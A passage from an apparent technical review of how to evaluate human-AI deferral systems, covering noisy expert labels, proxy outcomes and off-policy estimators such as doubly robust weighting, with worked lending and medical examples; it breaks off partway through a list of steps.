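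Labelling errors that the expert does not share can make deferral look worse than it is. Developers usually define a perfect deferral rule as one that sends the expert every case on which the model disagrees with the label, so mislabelled cases collect among those the expert receives. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) gave experts contract-reading questions that a model had apparently got wrong. On 29 of these, revised labels raised the experts' F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 34.9 to 79.4 per cent. The model's score rose from zero to 27.3 per cent, so some of its supposed mistakes were correct.

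### Independent readers

One remedy is to have other experts judge the cases without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. This works if their errors are unrelated to those of the original experts and the model. Blinding stops the experts from copying each other, but they may still make the same mistakes if they were trained in the same way or if the image lacks the necessary information.

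Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, measured how much a second set of readers can change a result. Fifty-one high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without advice from a deliberately imperfect model trained on labels from a public repository. Scored against the repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent with the advice. A radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the images and placed 23 of the 50 in an ambiguous grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, scored against the panel's labels, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

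The ranking of the model and the unaided students also changed. The model scored 70.0 per cent against the repository's labels, well above the students, but 77.8 per cent against the panel's labels, slightly below the students.

Much of the change came from dropping the ambiguous images. When the repository supplied the labels, seeing the model's answer had improved the students' score by 7.7 points on those images and by 2.5 points on the rest. On the images that the panel could not classify, the model had moved students' answers towards the repository's labels. Nobody knows whether the panel was closer to the truth than the repository. Agreement among the panel's members on the full grading scale was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they gave higher grades overall than the repository did. The study concerns advice to novices, so its numbers do not carry over to deferral to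 experts, but it does show that two expert-made references can support different conclusions about the same decisions.

Independent readings are also scarce. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) needed cases read by three dermatologists, so that it could compare each dermatologist with the models without using that dermatologist's own reading as the reference. Of 716 public cases with three readers, 318 had images that all three found usable, and the three sets of diagnoses could be reliably separated in only 78 of those. This selection changed the mix of cases, since the 78 had more diagnoses per case than the 240 that were dropped, and their dermatologists were less confident.

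### Inferring the truth from several readers

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate readers' accuracy without knowing any true answers. They assumed that each case has one true answer, that each reader has fixed error rates, and that readers' errors are independent of one another among cases with the same true answer.

For a yes/no question, let μ be the share of cases whose true answer is yes. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the probabilities that three readers answer yes when the truth is yes, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ the probabilities that they answer yes when it is no. The probability that all three answer yes is then

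μ · b₁b₂b₃ + (1 − μ) · a₁a₂a₃.

Similar formulas cover the other seven combinations of answers. The eight frequencies add up to one, so they give seven independent numbers, exactly enough for the seven unknowns. Two readers would give only three independent numbers for five unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three informative readers suffice if the independence assumption holds and we know whether each reader's answers tend to match or contradict the truth. In practice, a program guesses the error rates, uses them to calculate how likely each case is to be a yes, re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats the last two steps.

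Dawid and Skene's method helps most when some readers are much worse than others. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated workers sorting retail products, with three labels per product drawn from a pool of twelve workers, two of whom were adversarial. The method recovered 88.2 per cent of the true answers, compared with 81.2 per cent for a majority vote. When mediocre workers replaced the adversarial ones, its lead shrank to about three percentage points.

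The method can fail completely when readers share errors. Suppose three readers are each right 90 per cent of the time, and the first two make all the same mistakes because they trained together. The first two always agree, and the third agrees with them on 82 per cent of cases. With enough data, the method concludes that the first two are always right and the third is right 82 per cent of the time. This conclusion fits the data perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error. If one of the first two is the expert in a deferral system, that expert again scores 100 per cent.

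The same problem arises when AI models act as the readers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's method to set an upper bound on how often two models agree on a false claim, but warns that shared errors can push this bound below the observed rate. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) reduces the weight of AI agents built on the same underlying model so that together they count as about one vote. An evaluator of radiologists could do something similar, but would have to know which radiologists make the same mistakes.

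### Keeping the disagreement

In some cases, the available evidence may not establish a single answer. Dawid and Skene's model still assumes that there is one, and *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that this assumption conflicts with preserving the spread of opinion. The alternative is to score decisions against a distribution over plausible labels. Stutz and colleagues developed this approach for skin conditions, where dermatologists often list several possible diagnoses. If their readings of a rash make eczema 75 per cent likely and psoriasis 25 per cent, a diagnosis of eczema scores 0.75 and one of psoriasis scores 0.25.

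When a yes/no label is a 50–50 guess, every answer earns 0.5, so a specialist scores the same as a coin flip. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that uncertain labels can therefore hide any difference between an expert and a random labeller. This especially affects deferral systems, because the cases they defer tend to be ambiguous. An evaluator can report scores separately for cases with certain and uncertain labels, but this still assumes that the spread of opinion reflects real uncertainty. If all the readers make the same mistake, the wrong label will look certain.

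### Costs, arrests and other proxies

Later events can replace expert opinions as reference labels. For example, a biopsy may settle what a scan showed, and a cancer registry may reveal a tumour that everyone missed. But decisions influence who gets a biopsy, so these outcomes are also selectively observed. Many outcomes are also only proxies for what the institution cares about. A new arrest is a poor measure of reoffending, because some offenders are never caught and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

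The decision can also change the proxy's error rates. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, re-examined data on a programme of extra care for high-risk patients, in which the cost of a patient's care stood in for medical need. Among patients outside the programme, cost wrongly indicated high need in 37 per cent of those without it and missed 39 per cent of those with it. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64 and 13 per cent. Closer supervision would explain the difference, since it adds to the cost of care.

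Guerdan and colleagues therefore allow the proxy's error rates to depend on the decision. Let α be the proxy's false-positive rate under a given decision and β its false-negative rate. If the true risk for cases with features X is p, the proxy will be positive at the rate

q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p), so that p = (q − α) / (1 − α − β).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, for instance, a proxy rate of 34 per cent corresponds to a true risk of 40 per cent. Their training method builds this correction into the penalty for each prediction. When the proxy is positive, it replaces the usual penalty with

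[(1 − α) · L₁ − β · L₀] / (1 − α − β),

where L₁ and L₀ are the penalties the prediction would incur if the truth were positive or negative. A matching formula covers negative proxies. On average, the replacement equals the penalty that the true outcomes would have given. The method learns a separate model for each decision, using only the cases that received it, and gives more weight to cases that seldom did, so that the sample resembles the whole population.

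They tested this on artificial data in which they knew every outcome under both decisions. The task was to predict what would happen without intervention. The table gives accuracy with 60,000 cases for three settings of the proxy's error rates.

| Accuracy, per cent | α = 0, β = 0.4 | α = 0.1, β = 0.3 | α = 0.2, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.2 | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| True outcomes, decisions ignored | 61.6 | 61.0 | 60.5 |
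| Decisions separated, proxy error ignored | 51.4 | 68.2 | 75.1 |
| Full correction, error rates known | 73.7 | 73.4 | 72.5 |
| Full correction, error rates estimated | 69.1 | 66.0 | 66.6 |
| Ideal data | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.0 |

Removing all proxy error while ignoring decisions left accuracy near 61 per cent. Such a model estimates a mixture of the risk with and without intervention, so people whom the intervention helped appear to have been safe without it. Separating the decisions but treating the proxy as accurate failed badly when the proxy missed many true events. In the first column, a true risk of 50 per cent appears as 30 per cent, so a model with a 50 per cent threshold flags only people whose true risk exceeds 83 per cent. In the last column, the two kinds of error balance, so a risk of 50 per cent still appears as 50 per cent, and ignoring the proxy error did no harm.

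The fifth row shows that the correction, when it used estimated error rates, did worse than no proxy correction in two of the three settings. Estimating the rates requires outside knowledge, such as the true overall rate of the outcome or a type of case that certainly has the outcome. With the latter, any gap between the highest observed rate and 100 per cent counts as proxy error.

Guerdan and colleagues tested that assumption by adding proxy errors of known size to data from a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon and a trial of job training. When given the true error rates, the correction estimated each programme's average effect about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. But nobody in the Oregon data was certain to receive the diagnosis, and the highest predicted risks were 85 and 81 per cent. Even a perfect proxy would have seemed to miss at least 15 per cent of true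 cases, so corrections that relied on this assumption did poorly. Corrections that used the known overall rate of the outcome and a group at almost no risk worked well, but few institutions know the overall rate of an outcome they cannot observe.

The method also assumes overlap, unconfoundedness and proxy errors that do not vary with the recorded features. To score an expert this way, an evaluator would also need to assume that, among cases with the same true outcome, the proxy's errors are unrelated to the expert's decisions. This further assumption fails when the expert helped to produce the label.

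### Asking experts what would have happened

Sometimes the missing outcome can never be observed. In their August 2026 study of cardiac arrest, Shen and colleagues relied on doctors' estimates for the 1,429 patients with unknown outcomes. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them, and the other 562 had died of organ failure or another arrest, possibly after less aggressive treatment.

The estimates come from *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 38 international specialists. They reviewed cases by video in groups of three or four and could ask for more details from the patient's record. Each specialist then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing one of seven ranges from "no chance" to "more likely than not". The work took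 1,032 expert-hours and produced 4,381 estimates for 1,431 patients.

Doctors regard a 1 per cent chance of recovery as an important threshold. For 36.2 per cent of patients, all the specialists who reviewed the case put the chance below 1 per cent, and for 15.9 per cent they all put it at 1 per cent or higher. They were split on the remaining 47.9 per cent. So an evaluator who treats every death after withdrawal as proof that the patient could not have recovered makes an assumption that at least one specialist doubted in most of these cases.

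Two checks give the estimates some credibility. When specialists unknowingly reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, their answers typically did not change. Elmer and colleagues also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the specialists, and no specialist put any of these patients' chance of recovery below the range of 25 to 50 per cent. But this test included no patients with known poor outcomes, so a specialist who was optimistic about everyone would have passed it. When the specialists assessed patients who had died, they knew about the deaths. They had also gained their expertise in a field where withdrawing treatment hides the outcomes that would have corrected their mistakes.

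How an analyst combines the estimates can greatly change a model's predictions. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, trained models with ten treatments of the unknown outcomes, six of which used the specialists' estimates. On patients with known outcomes, all ten models had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.93. When training used the most optimistic estimate for each patient, the model put 0.6 per cent of the patients who had died after withdrawal below the 1 per cent threshold. When it used only cases where all three specialists saw almost no hope, the figure was 43.9 per cent. About a fifth of these patients got a chance of at most 1 per cent from one of the ten models and more than 10 per cent from another.

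Shen and colleagues found that training a model to agree more with the specialists could make it less accurate on patients with known outcomes. When they added the specialists' average estimates to the training data of a standard tree-based model, its average distance from the specialists fell from 40.5 to 16.4 percentage points. But its Brier score on patients with known outcomes, which is the average squared error of its probabilities, rose from 0.120 to 0.173. The model that came closest to the specialists scored 0.407, although its training had also put extra weight on known poor outcomes. Giving every patient with a known outcome the group's average chance of recovery, 68 per cent, would have scored about 0.22.

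The data fit two explanations of this trade-off. The specialists may have been right that the patients who died had worse prospects than survivors with similar recorded features, because of signs that the model's few inputs left out. Or the specialists may have been too pessimistic, and a model that imitates them learns their pessimism.

Because of that uncertainty, the panel can't serve as a neutral judge between the doctors and the model in a deferral system. The doctors who withdrew treatment and the specialists who reviewed their decisions learned from much the same cases, and specialists from the treating hospital gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere. The estimates are more useful as a range. Elmer and colleagues suggest that the most optimistic and most pessimistic specialists might set credible limits, and an evaluator could check whether the doctor, model and deferral system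 rank in the same order at both limits.

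## Estimates from logged decisions

Collecting specialists' opinions on missing outcomes is slow and expensive, so most institutions have to rely on a log of their past decisions. For each case, the log holds the recorded features x, the action a that someone took, and the payoff r that followed. Off-policy evaluation uses the log to estimate how a different decision rule would have performed. Each entry gives the payoff of only the action taken, which researchers call bandit feedback. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) contrasts this with full information, where the payoff of every available action is visible. Standard learning to defer needs full information, which a true label on every case provides by showing how any decision would have scored.

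### Three estimators

Suppose a lender has a log of 1,000 applications. A repaid loan earns $100, a default loses $400, and a refusal earns nothing.

| Applicants | Number | Approved | Propensity of approval | Repaid | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 600 | 480 | 0.8 | 456 | $75 |
| Self-employed | 400 | 120 | 0.3 | 108 | $50 |

The loan officers earned $42,000, or $42 per application. The lender wants to know what a model that approves everyone would earn. The average profit on past loans was $70, but that estimate is too high because salaried people received 80 per cent of the loans and make up only 60 per cent of applicants. Three common methods correct for this, and all assume unconfoundedness and overlap.

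The direct method fits an outcome model q̂(x, a), which predicts the payoff of action a in a case with features x. It then averages the predictions for the actions that the new rule π would take:

V = (1/n) Σ q̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)).

With a separate prediction for each group, this gives (600 × 75 + 400 × 50) / 1,000 = $65 per application. If the outcome model does not include employment, it predicts $70 for everyone, so the estimate is $70.

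Inverse propensity weighting uses only the cases in which the past action matches the new rule's. It divides each payoff by the estimated propensity p̂ of that action:

V = (1/n) Σ 1[aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] · rᵢ / p̂(aᵢ | xᵢ).

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each salaried loan counts 1.25 times and each self-employed loan 3.33 times, so the 480 salaried loans represent 600 applicants and the 120 self-employed loans represent 400. The estimate is again $65. Using the overall approval rate of 0.6 for everyone would give $70.

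The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses weighting to correct the outcome model's errors:

V = (1/n) Σ { q̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + 1[aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] · (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / p̂(aᵢ | xᵢ) }.

The outcome model that predicts $70 for everyone underestimates earnings on salaried loans by $5 on average and overestimates earnings on self-employed loans by $20. The weighted correction is (480 × 5 / 0.8 − 120 × 20 / 0.3) / 1,000 = −$5, which brings the estimate back to $65.

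| Estimate, $ per application | Direct | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models use employment | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Outcome model ignores it | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| Propensity model ignores it | 65 | 70 | 65 |
| Both ignore it | 70 | 70 | 70 |

In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) evaluated decision rules with this estimator, which statisticians already used for incomplete data. They showed that its bias is the average product of the error in the predicted payoff and the relative error in the propensity. Suppose the true value is $65, an outcome model overstates every payoff by $10, and the estimated propensities are 10% too high. The direct method would be off by $10, weighting by about $6, and the doubly robust estimator by about $1.

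They also tested the three methods on nine public classification datasets. For each case they picked one possible answer at random and revealed only whether it was right, repeating this 500 times. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator varied less. The direct method had a much larger bias. These conditions favoured weighting, because the researchers had picked the answers and so knew the exact propensities. Logs of human decisions don't contain propensities, so an analyst has to estimate them. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) uses the doubly robust estimator to learn from logs which language model should handle a query, and reports that ignoring the selection in the logs made the routing substantially worse.

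### When propensities are near zero

Suppose the officers had approved only four of the 400 self-employed applicants. The propensity is then 0.01, so each of the four loans counts 100 times. If one borrower defaults instead of repaying, the lender loses $500 and the estimate falls by $50 per application. With a propensity of 0.3, the same default would lower the estimate by $1.67 per application.

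The doubly robust estimator only partly solves the problem of high variance at small propensities. When the propensities are correct, the variance of the weighted estimate grows with the average of q² · (1 − p)/p, where q is the expected payoff and p is the propensity. The factor (1 − p)/p is 2.3 at a propensity of 0.3 and 99 at 0.01. The doubly robust estimator replaces q in this expression with the outcome model's error, which is usually smaller. It cannot remove the random variation in individual outcomes, such as one default among four loans.

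Analysts therefore often cap the weights. A low cap reduces variance but adds bias. With a cap of 10, one default moves the estimate by only $5, but the four loans represent only 40 applicants, and the calculation treats the other 360 as if lending to them would break even.

The danger is greater when a lender uses the log to search for a good rule, because a rule that matches a few lucky, heavily weighted cases can look like the best of all. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, proposed penalising this uncertainty. Their method chooses the rule with the lowest value of

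estimated loss + λ · √(variance / n),

where the loss uses capped weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They derived it from an upper limit on the true loss that holds with high probability. The penalty favours rules that stay close to past practice, where the log has plenty of data. They also found that the scale of the loss matters. If every loss is positive, a rule that never repeats a logged action gets an estimated loss of zero, the best possible, because no case counts against it. They therefore rescale losses to run from −1 to 0.

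If the propensity is exactly zero, the logs contain no outcomes to weight, so the weighted estimate assigns every such loan a value of zero. The direct method instead extrapolates from other kinds of applicant. Swaminathan and Joachims note that when past decisions never included some actions, it is easy to construct cases where learning stays suboptimal even with unlimited data.

### Why deferral needs fewer weights

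A deferral system sends some cases to the same experts whose decisions fill the log. If future experts act like past ones, the log already shows what they will earn on those cases. Only the model's cases need weights:

V = (1/n) Σ { g(xᵢ) · rᵢ + (1 − g(xᵢ)) · 1[aᵢ = f(xᵢ)] · rᵢ / p̂(aᵢ | xᵢ) }.

Suppose the lender sends all self-employed applicants to an officer and lets the model approve everyone with a salary. The officers' past decisions on self-employed applicants earned $6,000, and the model's approvals would earn 480 × 75 / 0.8 = $45,000. The system would therefore earn $51,000 in total, or $51 per application, which is more than the officers' $42 but less than the $65 from approving everyone.

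The $65 depends on the assumption that the 280 refused self-employed applicants would have been as profitable as the 120 approved ones. If officers had spotted unrecorded warning signs, and only 70 per cent of the 280 would have repaid, those loans would lose an average of $50 each. Approving everyone would then earn $37 per application, less than the officers do. The deferral system would still earn $51, because the log contains the results of the officers' decisions on self-employed applicants, whatever their reasons. The estimate for salaried applicants still depends on unconfoundedness, and the estimate for self-employed applicants depends on officers not changing their behaviour once the system is in use.

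This advantage also depends on how decisions are scored. If the score is profit, a refusal scores zero whether or not the applicant would have repaid. If the score is accuracy, a refusal is correct only if the applicant would have defaulted, which nobody knows. The log then lacks scores for the officer's refusals, so the deferred branch has gaps too. Filling them with the repayment rates of similar approved applicants would again penalise a well-informed officer.

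Comparing two decision-makers' accuracy takes less information than measuring the accuracy of either. Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. Approval scores Y and refusal scores 1 − Y. Subtracting 1 − Y from both leaves 2Y − 1 for approval and zero for refusal. Because 1 − Y is the same whoever decides, it cancels out when an evaluator compares the officer with the deferral system. The evaluator can therefore score a repaid loan as 1, a defaulted loan as −1 and a refusal as 0. The comparison still requires repayment rates for people whom the officer refused and the system would approve.

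### Training a model and a deferral rule on the log

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, turned this kind of estimate into a training method. Their model gives each action a probability π(a | x), and each expert decision costs C. They look for the model and deferral rule that maximise

Σ { g(xᵢ) · (rᵢ − C) + (1 − g(xᵢ)) · rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p̂(aᵢ | xᵢ) }.

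During training, g can take any value between 0 and 1. The simpler version first trains the model on all cases, then freezes it and trains the deferral rule. The joint version trains both together, so the model can be less accurate on cases that the expert handles well and more accurate on the rest. Both versions estimate propensities from the log and cap the weights at 10.

To test this, they converted datasets with known answers into logs. For each case, an expert picks a label, and the log records a payoff of 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. Scene (images) and TMC (text) had two types of simulated expert. One was a random forest, a standard machine-learning model, trained on 30 per cent of the data. The other type made errors at random, with three experts right 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the time. Two more datasets had labels from real crowd workers. In MLC, 18 people labelled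 images, and in Focus, five people each labelled the passages from biomedical journals. The table gives total payoffs on the test cases after subtracting the cost of expert decisions.

| Data and expert | Cost per expert decision | Expert alone | Model alone | Two-stage | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene, random forest | 0.3 | 341.3 | 376.3 | 379.2 | 423.3 |
| Scene, random errors | 0.3 | 294.8 | 358.1 | 364.7 | 391.9 |
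| TMC, random forest | 0.3 | 4,919.5 | 5,543.7 | 5,642.9 | 5,736.1 |
| TMC, random errors | 0.3 | 3,435.1 | 4,438.1 | 4,361.5 | 4,513.6 |
| MLC, real workers | 0.3 | 53.8 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| Focus, real workers | 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 |
| Focus, real workers | 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 231.3 | 237.5 |
| Focus, real workers | 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 |
| Focus, real workers | 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 |

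At a cost of 0.3, joint training beat the model alone by 19 per cent on MLC and by 2 per cent on TMC with random errors, though the 2 per cent difference was smaller than the standard error. On Focus, it gained nothing when expert time was free. At a cost of 0.1 it gained about 4 per cent over the better of the model and the experts, each working alone, and at 0.3 it assigned every case to the model and gained nothing. The results therefore depend heavily on the assumed cost. The experts with random errors were right 70 per cent of the time on average, but earned only 0.4 per case after the charge of 0.3.

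The "expert alone" in these comparisons is a worker drawn at random. Gao and colleagues also trained a personalised version that chooses which worker gets a deferred case. The expert branch then needs weights too, because each worker's results are logged only for the cases that worker received. On Focus, with free expert time, this version earned 270.4. Judging by the figures, there were about 300 test cases, so it was right on about 90 per cent of them. One of the five workers was right on 93 per cent of all cases, so always asking that worker would have earned about 279. Much of the apparent benefit seems to come from avoiding the weakest worker, who was right on 64 per cent.

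The gains also depended on a weak model. The MLC result used a neural network with only two hidden units. With eight, the model alone earned 77.7, almost as much as the joint system had earned with two, and the benefit of joint deferral fell from 12.7 to 8.7.

Under unconfoundedness, an expert's expected payoff on cases with features x is an average of the payoffs of the available actions, weighted by how often the expert takes each one. That average cannot exceed the payoff of the best action, so a model with enough data and flexibility would do at least as well as the expert on every kind of case, and deferral could add nothing. The gains from deferral in Gao and colleagues' method therefore come from the model's limitations. They explicitly rule out experts with private information, which would violate unconfoundedness, so their method leaves out one of the main reasons for deferring to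 a person.

In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) assign abstention the average payoff of the two possible actions plus a fixed bonus, instead of modelling the expert. They prove that, for a given bonus, the rule's shortfall against the best non-abstaining rule shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, rather than the usual 1/√n, where n is the number of logged decisions. The guarantee covers logs with unknown propensities if the estimates are good enough. Because the analyst chooses the bonus, the result cannot show whether any particular expert is worth deferring to.

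### What tests on fully labelled data can show

Researchers call such tests semi-synthetic because the cases and answers are real but the gaps in the data are artificial. The tests can show whether an estimator recovers the right value when its assumptions hold, and how quickly its accuracy falls as propensities shrink. They also let researchers score the finished system on every case, which a court or lender cannot do.

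Researchers design the selection in these tests themselves, so the tests cannot show that selection in real records meets the assumptions. Dudík and colleagues drew actions at random, which guarantees unconfoundedness and overlap. Gao and colleagues used random forests as experts, which decided from the same features that the model received. An estimator that does well in these conditions may still fail on bail court records, because judges also see the defendant.

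Real workers make a test more realistic, but they can break its assumptions. Suppose the model receives the same features for every passage in a group, half of the passages should get a "yes", and workers, who can read the text, answer correctly 90 per cent of the time. Workers say "yes" to half of the passages and are right about 90 per cent of those. Weighting therefore estimates that a model that always says "yes" would be right 90 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 50 per cent. The same error occurs with simulated experts who are right at a fixed rate, unless the features determine the answer. The joint systems still matched or beat the model alone in most of these tests, so training seems to tolerate some violation of the assumptions, but the researchers could see this only because they had the true labels.

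The artificial gaps can also leave out less information than real ones. In a yes/no task such as Focus, learning that "yes" was wrong reveals that "no" was right, so the log contains the full answer even though the training method does not use it. When a lender refuses a loan, the log does not show whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### When experts always decide alike

When experts make the same decision on every case of a certain kind, overlap fails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* handles this by treating their decision as the true label. A model predicts how likely an expert is to take the action that reveals the outcome. If that probability is below a threshold such as 5 per cent, the analyst records the outcome the experts evidently expected. Weighting then corrects for the remaining selection.

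The researchers tried this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the outcome was whether authorities removed the child from the home within two years. The added labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because workers consistently dismissed only a few kinds of referral. In a second, semi-synthetic version, the researchers set the outcome to negative for every referral with at most a 90 per cent predicted chance of investigation. A model trained without the added labels did badly on this version, but the researchers had set its outcomes so that the experts were right.

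In most institutions only one expert sees each case, so agreement is hard to observe. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) infer it by training a model to predict the experts' decisions and estimating how much each expert's past cases influence each prediction. A confident prediction suggests agreement if it draws on many experts' cases, but may reflect only individual habits if it depends on one or two experts. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out. They suggest checking how the results differ between demographic groups, but say this is not conclusive either.

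Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, built the same idea into their deferral method for settings with two actions and two possible payoffs. Where experts always chose one action, the method assumes that the other would have earned the lower payoff. They prove that the resulting bias cannot exceed the experts' own losses from mistakes on those cases. But the bias is zero for a model that copies those mistakes and reaches that limit for a model that corrects them all, so the method misses the improvement that an evaluator would most want to find.

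For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants have a recent bankruptcy, that officers always refuse such applicants, and that 80 of the 100 would repay. A model that approves all 100 makes 80 correct decisions, compared with the officers' 20. If the analyst labels all 100 as defaulters, the officers appear to make 100 correct decisions and the model none. Measured over all 1,000 applicants, the model's accuracy changes from six percentage points above the officers' to ten points below it.

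Gao and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with experts who were sometimes wrong. The experts always made the same choice on a fifth of cases. When those choices were all correct, the joint system earned 1,722.5 with the filled-in payoffs and 131.5 without them. When half of the choices were wrong, it earned 608.0 with them and −206.5 without. However, the researchers spread the errors at random over these cases, so there was no kind of case on which every expert was wrong, and the simulation did not test the main objection.

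They also found that decisions with more agreement were more accurate in two real datasets. Among 1,471 Twitter posts that crowd workers had checked for hate speech or offensive language, decisions with an estimated propensity above 0.99 scored an average of 0.478 out of 0.5, while those with a propensity between 0.5 and 0.6 averaged 0.038. In CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 human labels each, the most consistent decisions scored 0.9995 out of 1. But people can see what a photograph shows, and the reference labels for the posts were themselves human judgements. Experts can agree and still be wrong when they predict whether a defendant will fail to appear or a borrower will default.

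The filled-in payoffs improved results on both datasets, but deferral contributed little. With half of the hate-speech data used for training, the filled-in payoffs raised the model's total from 92.4 to 152.0, while the joint deferral system reached only 146.0. On 3,000 test photographs, they raised the model's total from 2,779.6 to 2,808.4, and joint deferral raised it to 2,818.8.

Whether to trust agreement thus depends on why the experts agree. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. If the law requires detention, judges' agreement to detain them is not evidence about their risk, although a deferral system could not release them either. Agreement is more trustworthy when experts regularly learn how similar cases turned out, and less so when the decision itself keeps them from discovering their mistakes, as when doctors withdraw life support.

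The 2023 method can detect new cases that resemble nothing in the log and send them to a person. Gao and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, with simulated people and a penalty of 0.05 per human decision. The model alone scored 6,083 and the joint system 19,912. With the detector, the system scored 43,066, the same as people alone, because it sent them every case. An operator needs some data from after the change in cases to set the detector's sensitivity.

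### Scoring a model on the cases it passed on

Evaluators can face the opposite gap when a vendor keeps its model secret. Imagine a hospital comparing two commercial tools that each read some scans and pass the rest to a radiologist. The hospital may sometimes need to rely on a tool when no radiologist is available, so it wants to know how well each tool would read the scans it passes on. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, define the counterfactual score as the average score a model would get if it could not abstain. They estimate it with a doubly robust formula:

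(1/n) Σ { μ̂(xᵢ) + (1 − Rᵢ) · (Sᵢ − μ̂(xᵢ)) / (1 − p̂(xᵢ)) }.

Here R is 1 when the model abstains, S is the score of its answer, μ̂ predicts that score from the features, and p̂ is the estimated probability of abstention.

Unconfoundedness is much easier to defend for a model's abstentions than for human decisions. The model abstains or answers without access to the true answer, so among cases with the same input, abstention is unrelated to whether its answer would be right. This holds as long as the test cases were not in the model's training data and the evaluator has the full input.

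Overlap is the harder condition to meet, because most models abstain whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Their answers to those cases are never seen and could be arbitrarily bad. Choe and colleagues therefore require the model to answer every kind of case at least occasionally. In one of their examples, a model answers all 50 easy cases correctly. It answers only ten of the 50 hard cases and gets eight right. Its accuracy on the cases it answers is 58 out of 60, or 97 per cent. Weighting each answered hard case by five gives 50 + 40 correct answers out of 100, so its accuracy without abstention would be 90 per cent.

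Choe and colleagues also simulated 1,000 datasets to see how often a 95 per cent confidence interval would miss the true difference between two models. With flexible models for μ̂ and p̂, the direct method's intervals missed it 91 per cent of the time, those from weighting 3 per cent and those from the doubly robust estimator 5 per cent. The doubly robust intervals were half as wide as those from weighting. With simple linear models, which could not capture either pattern, the doubly robust intervals missed the true difference every time. In a test on photographs, the doubly robust estimator correctly found no difference between two models with fixed thresholds, even though overlap failed. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the two models abstaining on similar cases and having similar scores on them.

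Vendors have little reason to add randomness to abstention decisions voluntarily, because abstaining can hide mistakes. Choe and colleagues cite a US investigation of 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. They propose that regulators require vendors to give evaluators a version that outputs an answer in an agreed fraction of cases where it would normally abstain.

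An institution that owns its model mainly lacks the expert's decisions on the cases the model kept, and randomization can help there too. Suppose a model would keep 800 applications, but the system sends a random 40 of them to a loan officer for the final decision. If decisions are scored by profit, multiplying the total profit from those 40 by 20 estimates what the officer would have earned on all 800, without any assumption about why the officer approved or refused applications.

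## Comparisons that use differences between decision-makers

Courts and hospitals often randomise cases unintentionally. A defendant's bail hearing goes to whichever judge is on duty, and a patient sees whichever doctor is on shift. If the timing is unrelated to the case, every judge receives a similar mix of defendants, even in characteristics that the record leaves out. But judges differ in the share of defendants they release. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) report in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that the most lenient fifth of New York City judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the strictest fifth about 61 per cent. The lenient judges' records therefore contain outcomes for people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. An evaluator can use these outcomes even if the judges knew things that are not in the record.

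### Contraction

Contraction, the method that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed in *The Selective Labels Problem*, has four steps:

1. Find the decision-maker with the highest approval rate and take the cases that this person approved, all of which have recorded outcomes.
2. Rank these cases by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest ones until the approval rate over the person's whole caseload matches that of a stricter decision-maker.
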